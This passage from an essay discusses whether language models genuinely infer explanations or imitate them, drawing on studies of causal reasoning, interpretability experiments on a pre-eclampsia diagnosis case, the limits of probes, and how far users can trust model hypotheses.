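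People rely on familiar content as well. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people and 46 models to infer causes and outcomes in everyday scenes. In one, Ali turns on the stove while coffee or stew is on the table. Of the people asked, 79% correctly said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of the stew. Some may have assumed that the story mentioned the stove because Ali was going to heat the stew, which is itself a reasonable abduction. Many models made similar errors, but DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, compared with 71% for people. Their answers resembled people's less because they avoided common mistakes.

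### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it forms an explanation, but very few have done this for abduction. Salimi and colleagues describe such work as in its early stages. They list basic open questions, including how a model represents competing hypotheses and whether it uses different parts of the network to generate and evaluate them.

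One of the clearest examples comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper right abdomen and abnormal liver tests, and asked the model for one other symptom to check. It answered "visual disturbances". Before it answered, internal features associated with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active, though the prompt never mentioned the condition. So did features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of those other disorders.

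This looks a lot like abduction, because the model represented an unstated cause alongside a rival and used the leading one to decide what to ask next. But the case was a textbook one, and the researchers could trace only part of the computation. In a harder case about heart disease, they couldn't tell whether the model had compared how likely the suggested symptom was under each diagnosis.

This result depended on suppressing the features. Researchers often use a probe, a simple program trained to read information from a model's internal activity, but a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about signs that a model is planning a story. *Pretty Linear Liars* reports that ordinary probes tend to favour features that don't have the expected effects when researchers change them.

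Studdiford and Lupyan also identified attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between words, that responded either to the abstract relation in a scene or to its particular content. Switching off the content-sensitive heads made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off the abstract ones had less effect than switching off heads at random. They conclude that everyday causal reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and models. If they are right about people, a model that relies on pattern matching may still be making inferences.

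### What would settle it, and does it matter?

A convincing test would combine an unfamiliar case with a change to the model's internal representations. Suppose a model is given a new version of Jenny's story and names a thief as the cause. Researchers then replace its internal representation of a thief with that of a dog. If the model is using a hypothesis, its other answers should change to match: it should predict paw prints instead of missing jewellery and no longer suggest calling the police. If it is only reproducing familiar phrases, the answers should change independently of one another or not at all. The test would be stronger if the story had invented names and a cause that people rarely write about. The pre-eclampsia experiment is a small version of this test, with one familiar disease and one answer.

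No experiment on explanations would persuade someone who thinks that inference requires understanding or experience of the world, because the disagreement is about what "inference" means.

Whether a language model infers explanations or imitates them matters little to someone who only needs hypotheses to test. Floridi and colleagues accept that a model's hypothesis may be identical to a person's, and recommend models for brainstorming. Laboratory tests can show whether a drug that Co-Scientist proposes kills leukemia cells, however the system arrived at it.

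Whether a model infers or imitates matters more when testing is slow or impossible, because the user then has to rely on the model's judgment of which explanation is best. A model that only imitates would be least reliable in unusual cases, where few people have written down the right explanation. Floridi and colleagues suggest trusting a model's explanation about as much as an anonymous forum post. That seems too little trust for the best current models on familiar problems, but it is sensible for an unusual case that nobody can check.

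They also warn of "over-abduction", the tendency to offer an explanation when none is justified. If a shop's sales fall by 2% in a week, a model can easily supply a cause, but the owner should first check whether sales often vary that much by chance.
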